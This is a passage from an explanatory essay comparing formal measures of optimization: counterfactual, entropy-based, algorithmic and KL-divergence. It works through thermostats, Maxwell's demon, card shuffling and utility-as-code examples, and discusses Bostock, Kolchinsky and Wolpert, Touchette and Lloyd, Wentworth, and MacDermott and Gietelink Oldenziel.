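Bostock's solution is to add up the share of a small change that the thermostat removes, over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 °C. For the thermostat with limited power, the total after 10 units of time is 19.96, and halving the power gives 9.98. The first total is about 20 because a thermostat that didn't react would leave the rooms spread over 40 degrees, while the real one brings the coldest up to 15 °C and the hottest down to 35 °C. This is a good measure of what the thermostat does, but it is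 close to measuring convergence over a basin, and the analyst has to choose how wide the basin is. Bostock prefers it to measuring how far the range of temperatures has shrunk, which requires comparing a degree at the start with a degree at the end. That comparison is natural for temperatures but not for every system. Bostock's total avoids it because each share comes from two movements of the same later variable.

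Bostock also tried the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection made up of three linked equations. With one choice of settings, all three variables settle at zero. But when Bostock took one of them as *A*, its score for the other two was negative, because its reactions let more of the initial change through. A whole system can therefore converge without one part bringing the others under control. Flint's definition can't capture this distinction because it applies only to the system as a whole. In another case, the two movements had opposite signs for a while, so the ratio was negative and had no ordinary logarithm.

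Some of the earlier counterexamples still apply. If Filan drinks slightly more one evening, he will probably miss less work if his liver reacts than if it keeps to its previous schedule, so the liver gets a positive score for his bank balance. Another problem arises when a better thermostat takes over whenever the first one fails to react. Preventing the first one from reacting then improves temperature control, so the first one gets a negative score.

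The result also depends heavily on which early variable we change. If we turn the dial up by a degree, the room gets a degree warmer when the thermostat can react, and stays the same when we hold the thermostat fixed. By this measure the thermostat amplifies the change infinitely, so its score is minus infinity. A system that follows instructions always gets a bad score for the variable that carries them. To avoid this, we have to know which variables are instructions and which are disturbances, and that requires knowing much of what the system is for.

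The measure also fails to exclude the ball in a valley of honey. Bostock's first set of equations describes the ball almost as well as the thermostat, if the pull of gravity along the slope replaces the thermostat's reading and the lowest point replaces 25 °C. With the pull as part *A*, the ball gets much the same score as the thermostat. However, an electrician can make a heater repeat yesterday's schedule, whereas nobody can make gravity pull on a ball as if it were somewhere else. If we allow only changes that an experimenter could make, the measure excludes the ball, but this reflects the limits of what experimenters can do more than any property of the ball.

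### Scrambling what a system knows

Bostock tried randomizing the optimizer's setting before trying to hold it fixed. In the earlier example, a room is hot, warm or cold, and a thermostat is set to high, low or off. "High" warms the room by one level, "low" keeps it as it is, and "off" lets it cool by one level. At first the settings match the room: the thermostat is on high in a cold room, on low in a warm one and off in a hot one, and these three cases are equally likely. After one step the room is always warm, and room and thermostat together have an entropy of 1.6 bits. If rooms and settings are instead paired at random, their joint entropy after one step is 2.7 bits, so matching them lowers it by 1.1 bits.

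This score depends on starting with a prearranged match. When Bostock started from all nine combinations with equal probability and let the thermostat create its own match, the score was zero. The thermostat reacts one step late, so from eight of the nine combinations the room ends up swinging between hot and cold forever. Zero therefore seems a fairer score than 1.1 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, had already developed a much fuller theory from the same idea. They wanted to distinguish information that is meaningful to a system from mere correlation, without assigning the system a goal from outside. They proposed that information is meaningful if the system needs it to keep existing.

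To measure this, they divide the world into a system and its environment and choose a period of time. They take the actual joint distribution of the two at the start, and a scrambled version that keeps their separate distributions but makes them statistically independent. They then run both versions under the same laws and compare how well the system survives. They measure survival as the negative of the system's entropy, so a system does well if it keeps itself in few states. They call the difference in survival between the two versions the viability value of the information.

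If we swap rocks between fields, about as many of them will have crumbled after a year as before, so their correlations with their surroundings have almost no effect on how long they last. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm ocean to cold air, but if we move it to another warm ocean, it will be much the same an hour later. But if we take birds that have hidden food in a forest and put each one in a random forest, they can't find their stores and are more likely to die. This test therefore separates the birds from the hurricane, which is difficult with many definitions based on convergence or stability.

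Kolchinsky and Wolpert also work through a model. Food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely, and an agent starts in the middle place and knows exactly where the food is. At each step it moves towards the food, and it eats as soon as it is within one place of it. If it goes without food for too long, it enters a high-entropy "death" state, from which it has almost no chance of returning. After five steps, complete scrambling has lowered the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits.

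The agent starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food, but it doesn't need all of it. If the food is in the second, third or fourth place, the agent can eat at once, so the difference between these places doesn't matter. To find the useful part, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the scrambling that destroys the most information without reducing viability. Here that means merging the three middle places, which leaves about 1.37 bits. The agent could lose the other 0.95 bits of correlation without harm. They also describe a version in which the agent moves away from food. The information then has a negative value, because the agent would survive better without it.

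The figure of 22.1 bits depends as much on how the model represents death as on the agent's skill. It is a difference in entropy, so it would be larger if the death state covered more arrangements, even if the agent behaved the same way. The figure of 1.37 bits is more stable because it depends only on which differences between environments affect survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use survival in place of a goal, and they acknowledge that this standard comes from the scientist, not the system. They defend it because it applies to any physical system, whether a rock or a city, and because an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else. They also hope that somebody will derive it from the system's own attractors. Low entropy is a convenient measure of survival because it doesn't require listing the states in which a bacterium is alive, but it is only a necessary condition for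 staying in a small set of such states. They point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while becoming something else.

Survival is too narrow a measure of optimization in general. An ordinary thermostat lasts about as long in a cold room as in a warm one, so if the system is the thermostat alone, its information about the temperature has zero value, as it would for a rock. A torpedo that follows a ship destroys itself when its information is accurate, but misses and sinks intact when the information is scrambled. The value of its information is therefore negative, as it is for the agent that runs away from food, even though the torpedo is doing exactly what its designers wanted. Kolchinsky and Wolpert were defining meaningful information and autonomous agency, not optimization, so these examples limit how far we can extend their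 theory but don't show that it fails at its own task.

### Which world without the system?

The proposals so far use different baselines, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the 16-temperature room starts at 14 °C and we want to know whether the thermostat optimizes for warmth. With the thermostat working, the room is at 19 °C after seven steps. The table compares this with four other scenarios.

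| What replaces the working thermostat | Room after seven steps | Effect of the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 °C | 5 degrees warmer |
| A thermostat stuck in its first state, heating | 21 °C | 2 degrees colder |
| A device that heats, cools or does nothing at random | about 14.3 °C on average | 4.7 degrees warmer |
| A default action | 14 °C if the default is "off", 21 °C if it is "heat" | either |

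So the thermostat optimizes for warmth compared with nothing, and for cold compared with a heater that is stuck on. If the goal is to get close to 19.5 °C, the thermostat does better than every alternative in the table. When a system does better at a goal than several baselines, that is some evidence that the goal is the right one, although the analyst still has to think of the goal and the baselines.

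Absence is the most intuitive baseline, but it is often unclear what should fill the gap. Removing a liver could mean leaving a hole, a dead liver or a transplant. Absence also lets the rest of the world react, which is how Shin gets into the Go game as a substitute. Such substitutes are common in ordinary life. If an engineer leaves, the company will probably hire another, and the bridge will get built anyway. The comparison then measures how hard the engineer is to replace, so a brilliant engineer in a city with many others just as good would score almost zero.

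A random baseline depends on what is randomized. If we scramble a chess computer's atoms, the result can't play chess at all. If we scramble only its choice among legal moves, we get a bad opponent. The second baseline is far more useful, but it assumes the rules of chess and the computer's ability to follow them. Using a default action as the baseline raises a similar problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows its default distribution to describe what happens if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. This is easy to specify for a machine with an off switch, but much harder for a person, who is always doing something.

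Bostock holds the system to its actual behaviour, which avoids having to choose a substitute. But this comparison shows only how the system responds to small changes. A heater on a timer that warms a cold house every morning, whatever the weather, scores zero because it reacts to nothing, even though the house would be freezing without it.

### Finding the agent before removing it

Abram Demski, an agent theory researcher who had a large part in inventing the bottle-cap example, has raised a more basic objection in an essay on meaning and agency. He starts with an example of Yudkowsky's, in which a friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. To measure the friend's optimization, we compare the arrival with what would have happened if the friend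 had turned at random.

Demski points out that this baseline doesn't match what Yudkowsky actually believes. Yudkowsky expects to reach the airport in good time by whatever route, because he thinks the friend is trying to get there and knows the way. To get random driving, he has to forget that the friend has a goal while keeping all his other beliefs. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would contain an "agency detector", because we have to identify an agent before we can selectively forget it. He concludes that the comparison can only check an agent we have already found.

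How much we forget also affects the score. If there are ten junctions with three ways out of each, and only one route leads to the airport, random turning succeeds once in 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 attempts, so the friend scores about 16 bits. That baseline assumes that the friend can still steer, brake and stay in lane. If we forget those skills as well, the car will crash at the first bend in nearly every case, so a safe arrival scores far more than 16 bits. Random turning seems like the natural baseline because we already think of the friend as a competent driver choosing a route, but it would not seem natural to somebody who had never seen a car.

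This seems to be a second circularity if the question is where the agents are, because we need a baseline to find the agent but can't construct the baseline until we have found the agent. There is no circularity if we already have a particular object in mind and want to know how much difference it makes. For example, someone can unplug a white box on the wall without knowing that it is a thermostat.

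This circularity is also less damaging than the first. Anything, including a rock, scores high if we choose a preference ordering to fit the outcome, but a boundary drawn in the wrong place will often give a low score. For example, if we draw it around the carpet and hold the carpet still, the temperature responds to a change as it did before. So we could try many boundaries without knowing where the agents are, and keep those that score well. This works best when the baseline comes from a physical operation, such as holding part of the room still. It is much less clear how it would work in Demski's case, where we have to remove something from a set of beliefs.

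Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a search of this kind. Their scores depend on the boundary between system and environment, the time period, and the initial distribution. They propose choosing these to maximize the scores, which might identify agents automatically. They leave the question of which score works best for this to future work.

Searching over boundaries and periods seems reasonable, but searching over initial distributions could bring back the first circularity. Suppose we choose a distribution in which landslides are about to come down in various places, and every rock lies just outside the path of the nearest one. Scrambling would put many of the rocks in a landslide's path, where they would be smashed. The rocks' positions then carry valuable information about the landslides, and a rock looks like an agent that knows how to stay safe. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure ignores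 any match present at the start and counts only information that a system later acquires from its environment. It should therefore exclude the rock, which acquires no information about the landslides. A bacterium that senses food as it swims would still score well.

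## Optimization as the reduction of entropy

Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat a system's own low entropy as a sign that it has survived. Under a related proposal, a process optimizes whatever it acts on to the extent that it lowers that thing's entropy. Daniel C starts from this idea in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), a post that grew out of work with Aram Ebtekar. For example, builders can turn nearly any of the vast number of possible arrangements of a house's materials into one of the few that match the plans, so an observer can predict where the bricks will end up without knowing where they started.

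In the 16-temperature room, the thermostat scores 3 bits because it reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 1, leaving only 19 and 20 °C, which are equally likely. Comparing the sizes of the basin and the target set also gave 3 bits, log₂(16/2), but the two measures differ when the final states are not equally likely. For example, if the lowest possible temperature is 16 °C, four starting temperatures lead to 19 °C and eight to 20 °C. The entropy then falls by about 2.7 bits, while log₂(12/2) is about 2.6.

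The calculation needs no goal, but it needs a distribution over starting states, so it cannot score a single run on its own. Someone who knows that the room starts at 14 °C also knows that it will end at 19 °C, so for that person the entropy is zero throughout.

Reading a thermometer also reduces uncertainty about a room's temperature, but it doesn't change the room. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), distinguish this from control. Reading the thermometer lowers the entropy only for people who know the reading, so lowering it for everyone requires acting on the room. The definition should therefore use the distribution of final states over all runs, as seen by someone who doesn't know any of the readings.

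### Where the missing bits go

A closed system cannot lower its own entropy if we describe it completely. In classical mechanics, two different complete states never evolve into the same state, so each state's probability moves intact to a single later state. If 16 states each start with a probability of 1/16, 16 states will each have a probability of 1/16 later, and the entropy will still be 4 bits.

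The room loses 3 bits only because its description leaves out the equipment. Suppose a counter shows how many steps the heater or cooler has run. A room that ends at 19 °C started at one of eight temperatures, and the counter shows which one. It reads 0 if the room started at 19 °C and 7 if it started at 12 °C. The same holds for rooms that end at 20 °C. The final temperature and the counter together have 2 × 8 = 16 equally likely values, or 4 bits, which identify the starting temperature. Without a counter, something else must carry those 3 bits, such as the remaining fuel or the air outside.

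The commenter who argued that no closed physical system satisfies Flint's definition is therefore right, but part of a closed system can converge if the rest absorbs the entropy that part loses. The analyst then has to draw a boundary around the part whose entropy falls, which abandons Flint's insistence on looking only at whole systems.

The universe has no surroundings to absorb its entropy, so its optimization score is exactly zero in a complete description. This agrees with Flint's conclusion that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. But it seems to converge strongly if we count each large-scale pattern of matter as one state.

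Physicists avoid this result by counting the detailed states in each pattern. If pattern *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and contains *n<sub>i</sub>* detailed states, the entropy becomes Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂(*n<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*). For example, a system might have 1,024 detailed states, of which 16 each form their own unusual pattern and the other 1,008 all look uniform. Suppose it starts in one of the 16 unusual patterns, each equally likely, and ends up looking uniform. Our uncertainty about the pattern falls from 4 bits to zero, but the physicists' entropy rises from 4 bits to log₂ 1,008, or almost 10.

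The entropy rises because the states are grouped, since the complete description still has 4 bits. Touchette and Lloyd explain that coarse-grained entropy usually grows even without noise, because a grouping of finite size blurs trajectories that started close together. *Convergence, and lack of convergence, of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (2024) proves that such a blurred distribution settles into equilibrium if the system mixes its states thoroughly enough, and uses billiards on triangular tables as an example.

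Daniel C derives a version of the second law of thermodynamics for the weighted entropy, assuming that the probability of the next pattern depends only on the present one. A single transition can then lower the entropy, but 2<sup>−(change in entropy)</sup> averages at most 1 over all transitions, so the average change cannot be negative. By this measure, optimization is never above zero for either the universe or the metal bar whose heat evens out.

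### Three ways to turn three coins

Suppose three coins are each equally likely to show heads or tails, and some process leaves all three showing heads. Their entropy falls from 3 bits to zero. Daniel C distinguishes three ways this can happen without lowering total entropy.

A machine could force every coin to show heads and keep no record of how each one lay before. The 3 bits then go into the surroundings as waste heat. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat at about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at room temperature.

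A robot with a blank memory could instead look at each coin, turn over the tails and remember which ones it turned. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that guards a small door between two halves of a container of gas, works the same way. It opens the door only to molecules coming from the left, until all of them are on the right. A molecule on the right may have started there or come through the door, so the demon's memory has to record which. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the thought experiment to a single molecule that could be in either of two chambers. Physics Today's *Information from Maxwell's demon to Landauer's eraser* compares this system to one bit.

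Finally, the robot might already have an accurate photograph of the coins. It turns over those that show tails in the photograph, and its memory stays as full as it was.

| Route | Coins | Robot's memory | Added to surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Measurement | 3 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Existing information | 3 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 |

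The total entropy in the photograph example starts at 3 bits rather than 6 because the photograph and the coins contain the same information. Their mutual information, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits, and turning the coins reduces it to zero.

The three routes often form stages of one process. Daniel C points out that the demon could first copy the molecules' positions and then use the copy to work the door, in which case its memory fills up entirely during the copying. A robot that tidies coins all day will also run out of memory eventually, and when it erases its records it gives off waste heat. A thermostat does this constantly, because each new temperature reading replaces the last.

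### What a controller gains by looking

A heater on a timer runs at the same hours whatever the temperature. Engineers call this open-loop, or blind, control. A thermostat uses feedback, or closed-loop control, because its action depends on a measurement. Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much the measurement can help:

entropy removed with feedback ≤ the most that blind control can remove + the mutual information between controller and system.

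If a robot can only turn coins over or leave them alone, blind control removes no entropy, because a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails stays that way when turned over. To remove 3 bits, the robot therefore needs at least 3 bits of information about the coins. If it misreads each coin one time in ten, each reading gives it only 0.53 bits. After the robot turns over the coins it reads as tails, each coin has a one in ten chance of showing tails, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. The robot has then removed 0.53 bits per coin, the most that the limit allows.

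A controller can also have information and still fail to reduce entropy. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), consider devices that correct a quantity in proportion to a noisy reading. Suppose a thermometer's errors and the room's temperature follow bell curves of equal width. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the temperature. A device that corrects by the full reading replaces the room's variation with the thermometer's, which is just as large, so the entropy stays the same. If the device corrects by half the reading, the entropy falls by half a bit, the largest reduction possible.

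The proof in the 2004 paper groups the runs by the controller's measurement. Within a group, the controller cannot tell the starting states apart, so it acts blindly and cannot remove more entropy than the blind maximum. On average, the entropy within these groups is the original entropy minus the mutual information. Recombining the groups can't lower the entropy, so the inequality follows. The blind maximum has to be taken over every possible starting distribution, because each measurement leaves a different one.

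If we know the blind maximum, we can also use the inequality to learn about the controller. Someone who repeatedly sees the coin-turning robot leave three heads can conclude that it has at least 3 bits of information about the coins. This is useful to anyone who hopes to detect from behaviour alone that a system represents its surroundings.

The inference fails when blind control can remove a lot of entropy. Suppose the room can never get warmer than 27 °C and its heater is jammed on. After 15 steps every starting temperature has led to 27 °C, so the jammed heater has removed all 4 bits without measuring anything, while the thermostat removes only 3. The inequality therefore does not show that the thermostat has any information about the room, even though the thermostat does have some. A more serious problem for the definition is that it makes the jammed heater the better optimizer.

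The simple definition also gives a score of zero to a controller that only keeps entropy from rising, however long it does so. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems in which every available action makes a small uncertainty grow. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, a controller has to gather at least one bit per step to hold the entropy steady. Such a controller would score well compared with blind control, under which the entropy would keep rising, but the score would then depend on a baseline as well as on the change in entropy.

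Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, but they do not claim that control is only the lowering of entropy. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) mentions Delvenne and Sandberg's 2013 proposal to extend the limit to more general cost functions. The analyst must supply a goal for that extension, because a cost function specifies which outcomes are worse.

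### Can a single state have an entropy?

Ordinary entropy depends on a probability distribution, which may differ between observers. In his introductory *Draft*, Altair accepts this kind of dependence for optimization. For example, the more we know about the rocket beforehand, the fewer bits of optimization we attribute to it.

Daniel C finds this unsatisfactory. The more free space the demon has in its memory, the more molecules it can still sort, and an outsider's opinion about the contents shouldn't change that. The post therefore uses algorithmic entropy. In the simplest case, this is the Kolmogorov complexity of a state, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. Each state then has an entropy without needing a distribution. A million coins that all show heads have a low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can print "heads" a million times. Most other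 arrangements have an entropy of about a million bits.

Suppose the demon's memory contains the first million binary digits of π. They look random, but a short program can print them, so the demon could store the program instead and free nearly all the space. If the contents can't be compressed, it can make room only by erasing records, which produces heat. The same reasoning applies to the other routes. A machine that compresses its waste before releasing it adds less entropy to the surroundings, as long as it does so before the heat spreads out and the pattern is lost.

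Algorithmic entropy does not depend on an observer's beliefs, but the analyst still has to choose how to group the detailed states and how to encode each group as a string. The choice of computer also matters, although Daniel C cites an argument by Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter that the effect is small for realistic pairs of computers. That is plausible for a gas, where the entropy is enormous, but a difference of a few dozen bits between two computers would be far larger than the thermostat's 3 bits. No general method can find the shortest program for every string, so a demon that does not recognize the digits of π may never free the space that it could in principle.

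Daniel C says that if an observer learns what is in the demon's memory, that knowledge must be physically stored somewhere, for example in the observer's brain, and the observer could use it to help clear the memory, just as the robot used its photograph. This seems right, but it means that how much entropy can be removed from the memory depends on who is trying to remove it. The amount is still objective, because what someone knows about the memory is a physical fact about them and the memory.

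A more serious problem for a definition of optimization is that algorithmic entropy is low only for outcomes that have short descriptions. Suppose a robot always arranges a million coins to match one fixed, random-looking list. Ordinary entropy falls from a million bits to zero, because every starting arrangement leads to the same result. Algorithmic entropy hardly changes, since a typical starting arrangement and the final one each take about a million bits to describe. If the description could refer to the list, the final arrangement would take very few bits to describe. But the list is the robot's goal, so the analyst would have to know the goal before measuring the optimization.

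### Freezing water and shuffling cards

When a gram of water freezes, its entropy falls by about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits as it gives off waste heat. A freezer at −18 °C takes up slightly more entropy, about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits, so the second law holds. A librarian who puts a million jumbled books in order removes about 18 million bits, which is less than freezing a million-billionth of a gram of water removes.

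One could accept water as an optimizer, as Flint accepts the ball in the valley, but the ball was supposed to be a weak case, and the ice's entropy reduction is several quadrillion times the librarian's. To reverse the ranking, we could count only the positions of the books and ignore molecules. Anyone would do this in practice, but it means choosing the variables according to what we care about.

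Another repair counts only the entropy that a process removes beyond the most that blind control could remove. Water freezes without any information about its molecules, so it scores zero. A librarian who can only move books has to read their titles to sort them, so the whole reduction counts. This is a clear improvement, but it depends on which actions we allow. If we allow pulping every book, blind control can also eliminate all uncertainty about their order.

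Weighting by the number of molecular states gives a sensible result for the universe and the metal bar but an absurd one for the thermostat. Warm air has more of these states than cold air. Heating a sealed room with 30 cubic metres of air from 12 to 19 °C raises the air's entropy by about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> bits, which makes the 3 bits from the list of temperatures negligible. A thermostat would therefore count as optimizing the air when it cools the room and as doing the opposite when it heats it. Treating all 16 temperatures as equal works for the thermostat, but equal weighting makes the universe look like a powerful optimizer.

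A dealer who shuffles cards is trying to raise entropy. A new pack of 52 cards comes in a known order, so its entropy is zero. After a thorough shuffle, all 52! orders are equally likely and the entropy is about 226 bits. By the definition, the dealer scores −226 bits, which is worse than the score of zero for leaving the pack alone. Yet the dealer reliably achieves the goal of an unpredictable order. The pack may start out sorted by suit, sorted by number or in the order left by the last game, and it ends up just as unpredictable. If someone rearranges a few cards halfway through, the dealer keeps shuffling and gets the same result.

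Reversing the sign for such cases would not help, because an explosion also raises entropy. A better reply is that we have chosen the wrong subsystem. The dealer controls how much the players know about the order of the cards. They may have anything from 0 to 226 bits of information before the shuffle, but always have close to zero afterwards, so uncertainty about how much they know does fall. This describes shuffling well, but we would hardly have thought to measure the players' knowledge without knowing what shuffling is for.

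Even the size of the increase in entropy is a poor measure of the dealer's success. A machine that shuffles according to a random 64-bit number can produce at most 2<sup>64</sup> orders, so it adds no more than 64 bits of entropy to a new pack. But if the players can't work out the number, its packs serve them as well as any others. The librarian wants one order to have all the probability, while the dealer wants every order to be equally likely. To credit both, we would have to compare the distribution each produces with the distribution each is aiming for.

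## Optimization as divergence between probability distributions

KL divergence measures how many extra bits are needed when a code is built for the wrong distribution. Under this measure, both the librarian and the card dealer can count as optimizing. A new pack in a known order is about 226 bits away from the dealer's goal of making all orders equally likely, and a thorough shuffle reduces that distance to zero. The shuffle therefore counts as a gain of 226 bits, whereas under the entropy definition it counted as a loss of the same size.

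Any definition of optimization that compares probability distributions needs a second distribution as a reference, and proposals differ mainly in how they choose it. An analyst can construct it from a utility function, which introduces a goal, or can use the distribution of outcomes that would occur by default or the system's own long-run behaviour.

### A code for the world someone wants

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) showed that an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average length of a description of the world, given the right code. An efficient code gives short strings to common outcomes and long strings to rare ones, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter *e*. The best length for an outcome with probability *Q* is −log₂ *Q* bits. Wentworth builds the code for the world the agent wants rather than the actual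 one. If somebody wants a house, a finished house gets a short string and a pile of timber gets a long one, so building the house shortens the description.

To turn a utility function *u* into such a code, we give each outcome *x* the probability

*Q*(*x*) = 2<sup>*u*(*x*)</sup> ÷ *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of 2<sup>*u*</sup> over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a room has four possible states and its owner gives them the utilities below. Then *Z* is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8.

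| State of the room | Utility | Target probability | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Cool | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Cold | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Hot | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

In every row the utility and the code length add up to 3, which is log₂ *Z*. This is no accident, because −log₂ *Q*(*x*) = log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*). Averaging over the outcomes that actually occur gives

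average code length = log₂ *Z* − expected utility.

The agent can't change *Z*, so each unit of expected utility it gains shortens the average description by exactly one bit. Conversely, we can take any code and use log₂ *Q* as a utility function.

The construction can fail if there are infinitely many outcomes. If each extra paperclip is worth one more unit, without limit, then *Z* is infinite and no such code exists. In the discussion, Wentworth proposed capping the number of paperclips and then repeatedly raising the cap. As the cap rises, the descriptions get longer, but one more paperclip always saves one bit.

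The average code length is the entropy of the actual outcomes plus their KL divergence from the target distribution. If the room is always comfortable, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 1 bit. If all four states are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits and the divergence is only 0.25 bits. The erratic room is therefore closer to the target distribution, although its owner would much rather have the comfortable one. So getting closer to the target distribution isn't the same as raising expected utility, unless the entropy is fixed.

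Wentworth points to thermodynamics as a setting where the entropy can be fixed. In other settings, he adds variables until it is fixed. For example, if an agent can decide something by flipping a coin or rolling a die, we can suppose that both always happen and include both results in the description. The total entropy is then about 3.6 bits whichever the agent uses.

The card dealer example shows why entropy and divergence need to be separated. A target in which all orders are equally likely corresponds to a utility function that gives every order the same value, so each order takes 226 bits to describe. Before the shuffle, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 226 bits. Afterwards, the entropy is 226 bits and the divergence is 0. Their sum is the same, so the shuffle doesn't change expected utility. The dealer wants the order to be unpredictable, which a utility function over individual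 orders cannot represent.

### Two bits or twenty

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tested this idea as a measure of optimization in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and found that its bits are just units of utility. Moving the room from cold to comfortable saves 2 bits. If the owner multiplies all the utilities by ten, the same move saves 20 bits, even though every choice stays the same because the scale of a utility function doesn't affect what an agent prefers.

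Wentworth had noticed that each utility function gives a family of codes, one for every positive multiplier, but he argued in the comments that compression gives an absolute sense of large and small changes, which utility lacks. Someone asked about a person who likes three quarters of all 2<sup>100</sup> possible states. Knowing that the world is in a liked state shortens its description from 100 bits to about 99.6, and Wentworth thought this small reduction was right for such an easy target.

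That result is right, but it comes from counting states, as in the 2008 formula, not from Wentworth's code. In his code, moving the world from a disliked state to a liked one saves 1 bit if liked states have utility 1 and the others 0, and 10 bits if liked states have utility 10.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also tried measuring utility from the worst outcome upwards. They took the share of expected utility above that minimum that comes, by default, from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and defined the score as minus the logarithm of that share. If the room's four states are equally likely by default, two thirds of this utility comes from the comfortable state, so reaching it scores about 0.6 bits. Multiplying every utility by ten makes no difference. But adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 that can never happen raises the score to almost exactly 2 bits, the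 figure that the 2008 formula gives. They describe the effect as making the score arbitrarily low. Here the score rises instead, but their complaint is fair, since an impossible outcome should not affect the score.

In a sequel that appeared in August 2023, they listed what they wanted from a measure that takes a default distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function:

- Small changes to any of the three should change the score only slightly.
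- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should change nothing.
- Adding the same number to every utility should change nothing.
- If expected utility stays at its default level, the score should be zero.
- Higher expected utility should always mean a higher score.
- If a coin flip decides which of two distributions the agent brings about, the score should be the average of their two scores.

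They proved that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is the expected value of the original utility function after a change of scale and zero point. The coin-flip condition makes the score an average over single outcomes. Because higher expected utility always means a higher score, the score ranks distributions as the original utility function does. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two functions that rank all distributions alike can differ only in scale and zero point. The fourth condition sets the zero point at the default's expected utility.

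We could, for instance, divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. Always keeping the four-state room comfortable raises expected utility from 0.75 to 2. This gain is 0.625 when divided by the difference between comfortable and cold, and multiplying the utilities by ten does not change that. It is 1.25 when divided by the difference between comfortable and cool.

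They call this an impossibility result because they had a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not just repeat expected utility. The proof does not rule out a scale that depends on the default distribution in some illuminating way, but they consider it moderately strong evidence against finding one, which seems about right.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the coin-flip condition. His measure starts from disturbance, the KL divergence between the default distribution and another one, which can be defined without a goal. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good as the agent's, so changes that don't improve the result add nothing to the score. For example, suppose a room is comfortable half the time by default and a heater raises this to three quarters. No smaller disturbance would make the room comfortable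 as often, so the heater scores about 0.2 bits.

If the heater always keeps the room comfortable, the score is infinite, because a code for an always comfortable room has no codeword for the uncomfortable states that occur by default. Taking the divergence in the other direction would give 1 bit, the same as the 2008 formula.

Garrabrant's measure does not depend on the scale of the utilities, but it still uses them to rank results. All these measures therefore take a goal as given. A goal-free measure would have to keep the disturbance and drop the utilities.

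### Bits that shrink along a chain

In 2022 Wentworth measured optimization as the KL divergence of the distribution of outcomes with an optimizer from the default distribution. In his example, a marble is equally likely by default to be in any of 16 slots in a box. If we tip the box, shake it and set it down, the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. The divergence is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits, and we can calculate it without knowing whether anybody wanted the marble there.

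He then proved that these bits can shrink but not grow as an optimizer's effects spread through the world. Suppose a thermostat always sends the command "heat", while by default "heat" and "cool" would be equally likely. The command's divergence from the default is 1 bit. If it passes through a faulty connection that swaps the two commands 10% of the time, the heater receives "heat" 90% of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.53 bits. After a second such connection, the heater receives "heat" 82% of the time, and the divergence falls to 0.32 bits.

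The proof calculates the divergence for two neighbouring links of the chain together, in two ways:

- It equals the divergence at the earlier link plus zero, because from there on the world works in the same way with or without the optimizer.
- It also equals the divergence at the later link plus an amount that is never negative.

The divergence at the later link therefore cannot exceed the divergence at the earlier one. Information theorists call this a data-processing inequality. A commenter pointed out that Cover and Thomas's standard textbook already contains the result for simple chains, as a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

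One reader applied the theorem to someone playing an online game for an hour with 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. The player makes 36 million binary choices, so even perfect play cannot guarantee an event whose default probability is below 2<sup>−36,000,000</sup>. This limit holds if the default inputs are random, but another reader objected that a game receives no inputs when its player has walked away. With that default, any keystroke has a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, and the theorem sets no limit. Wentworth agreed that where the default comes from was outside the scope of his work.

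The theorem uses bits to limit how precisely someone can steer the world, not how large an effect they can have. A commenter imagined sending a few lines of code, perhaps only a few hundred bits, that start a superintelligent AI, which then transforms the world. Wentworth accepted this but replied that choosing what the AI aims for would take more bits.

Comparing with a default also removes much of the analyst's freedom in choosing the state space. Adding four variables that always return to zero raised the thermostat's score by 4 bits when we counted states. If the variables return to zero with or without the thermostat, they add nothing to the divergence. Splitting each temperature into two equally likely half-degrees also leaves the divergence unchanged. Grouping states can lower the divergence but never raise it, because grouping is a form of data processing.

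### A device that spoils the temperature

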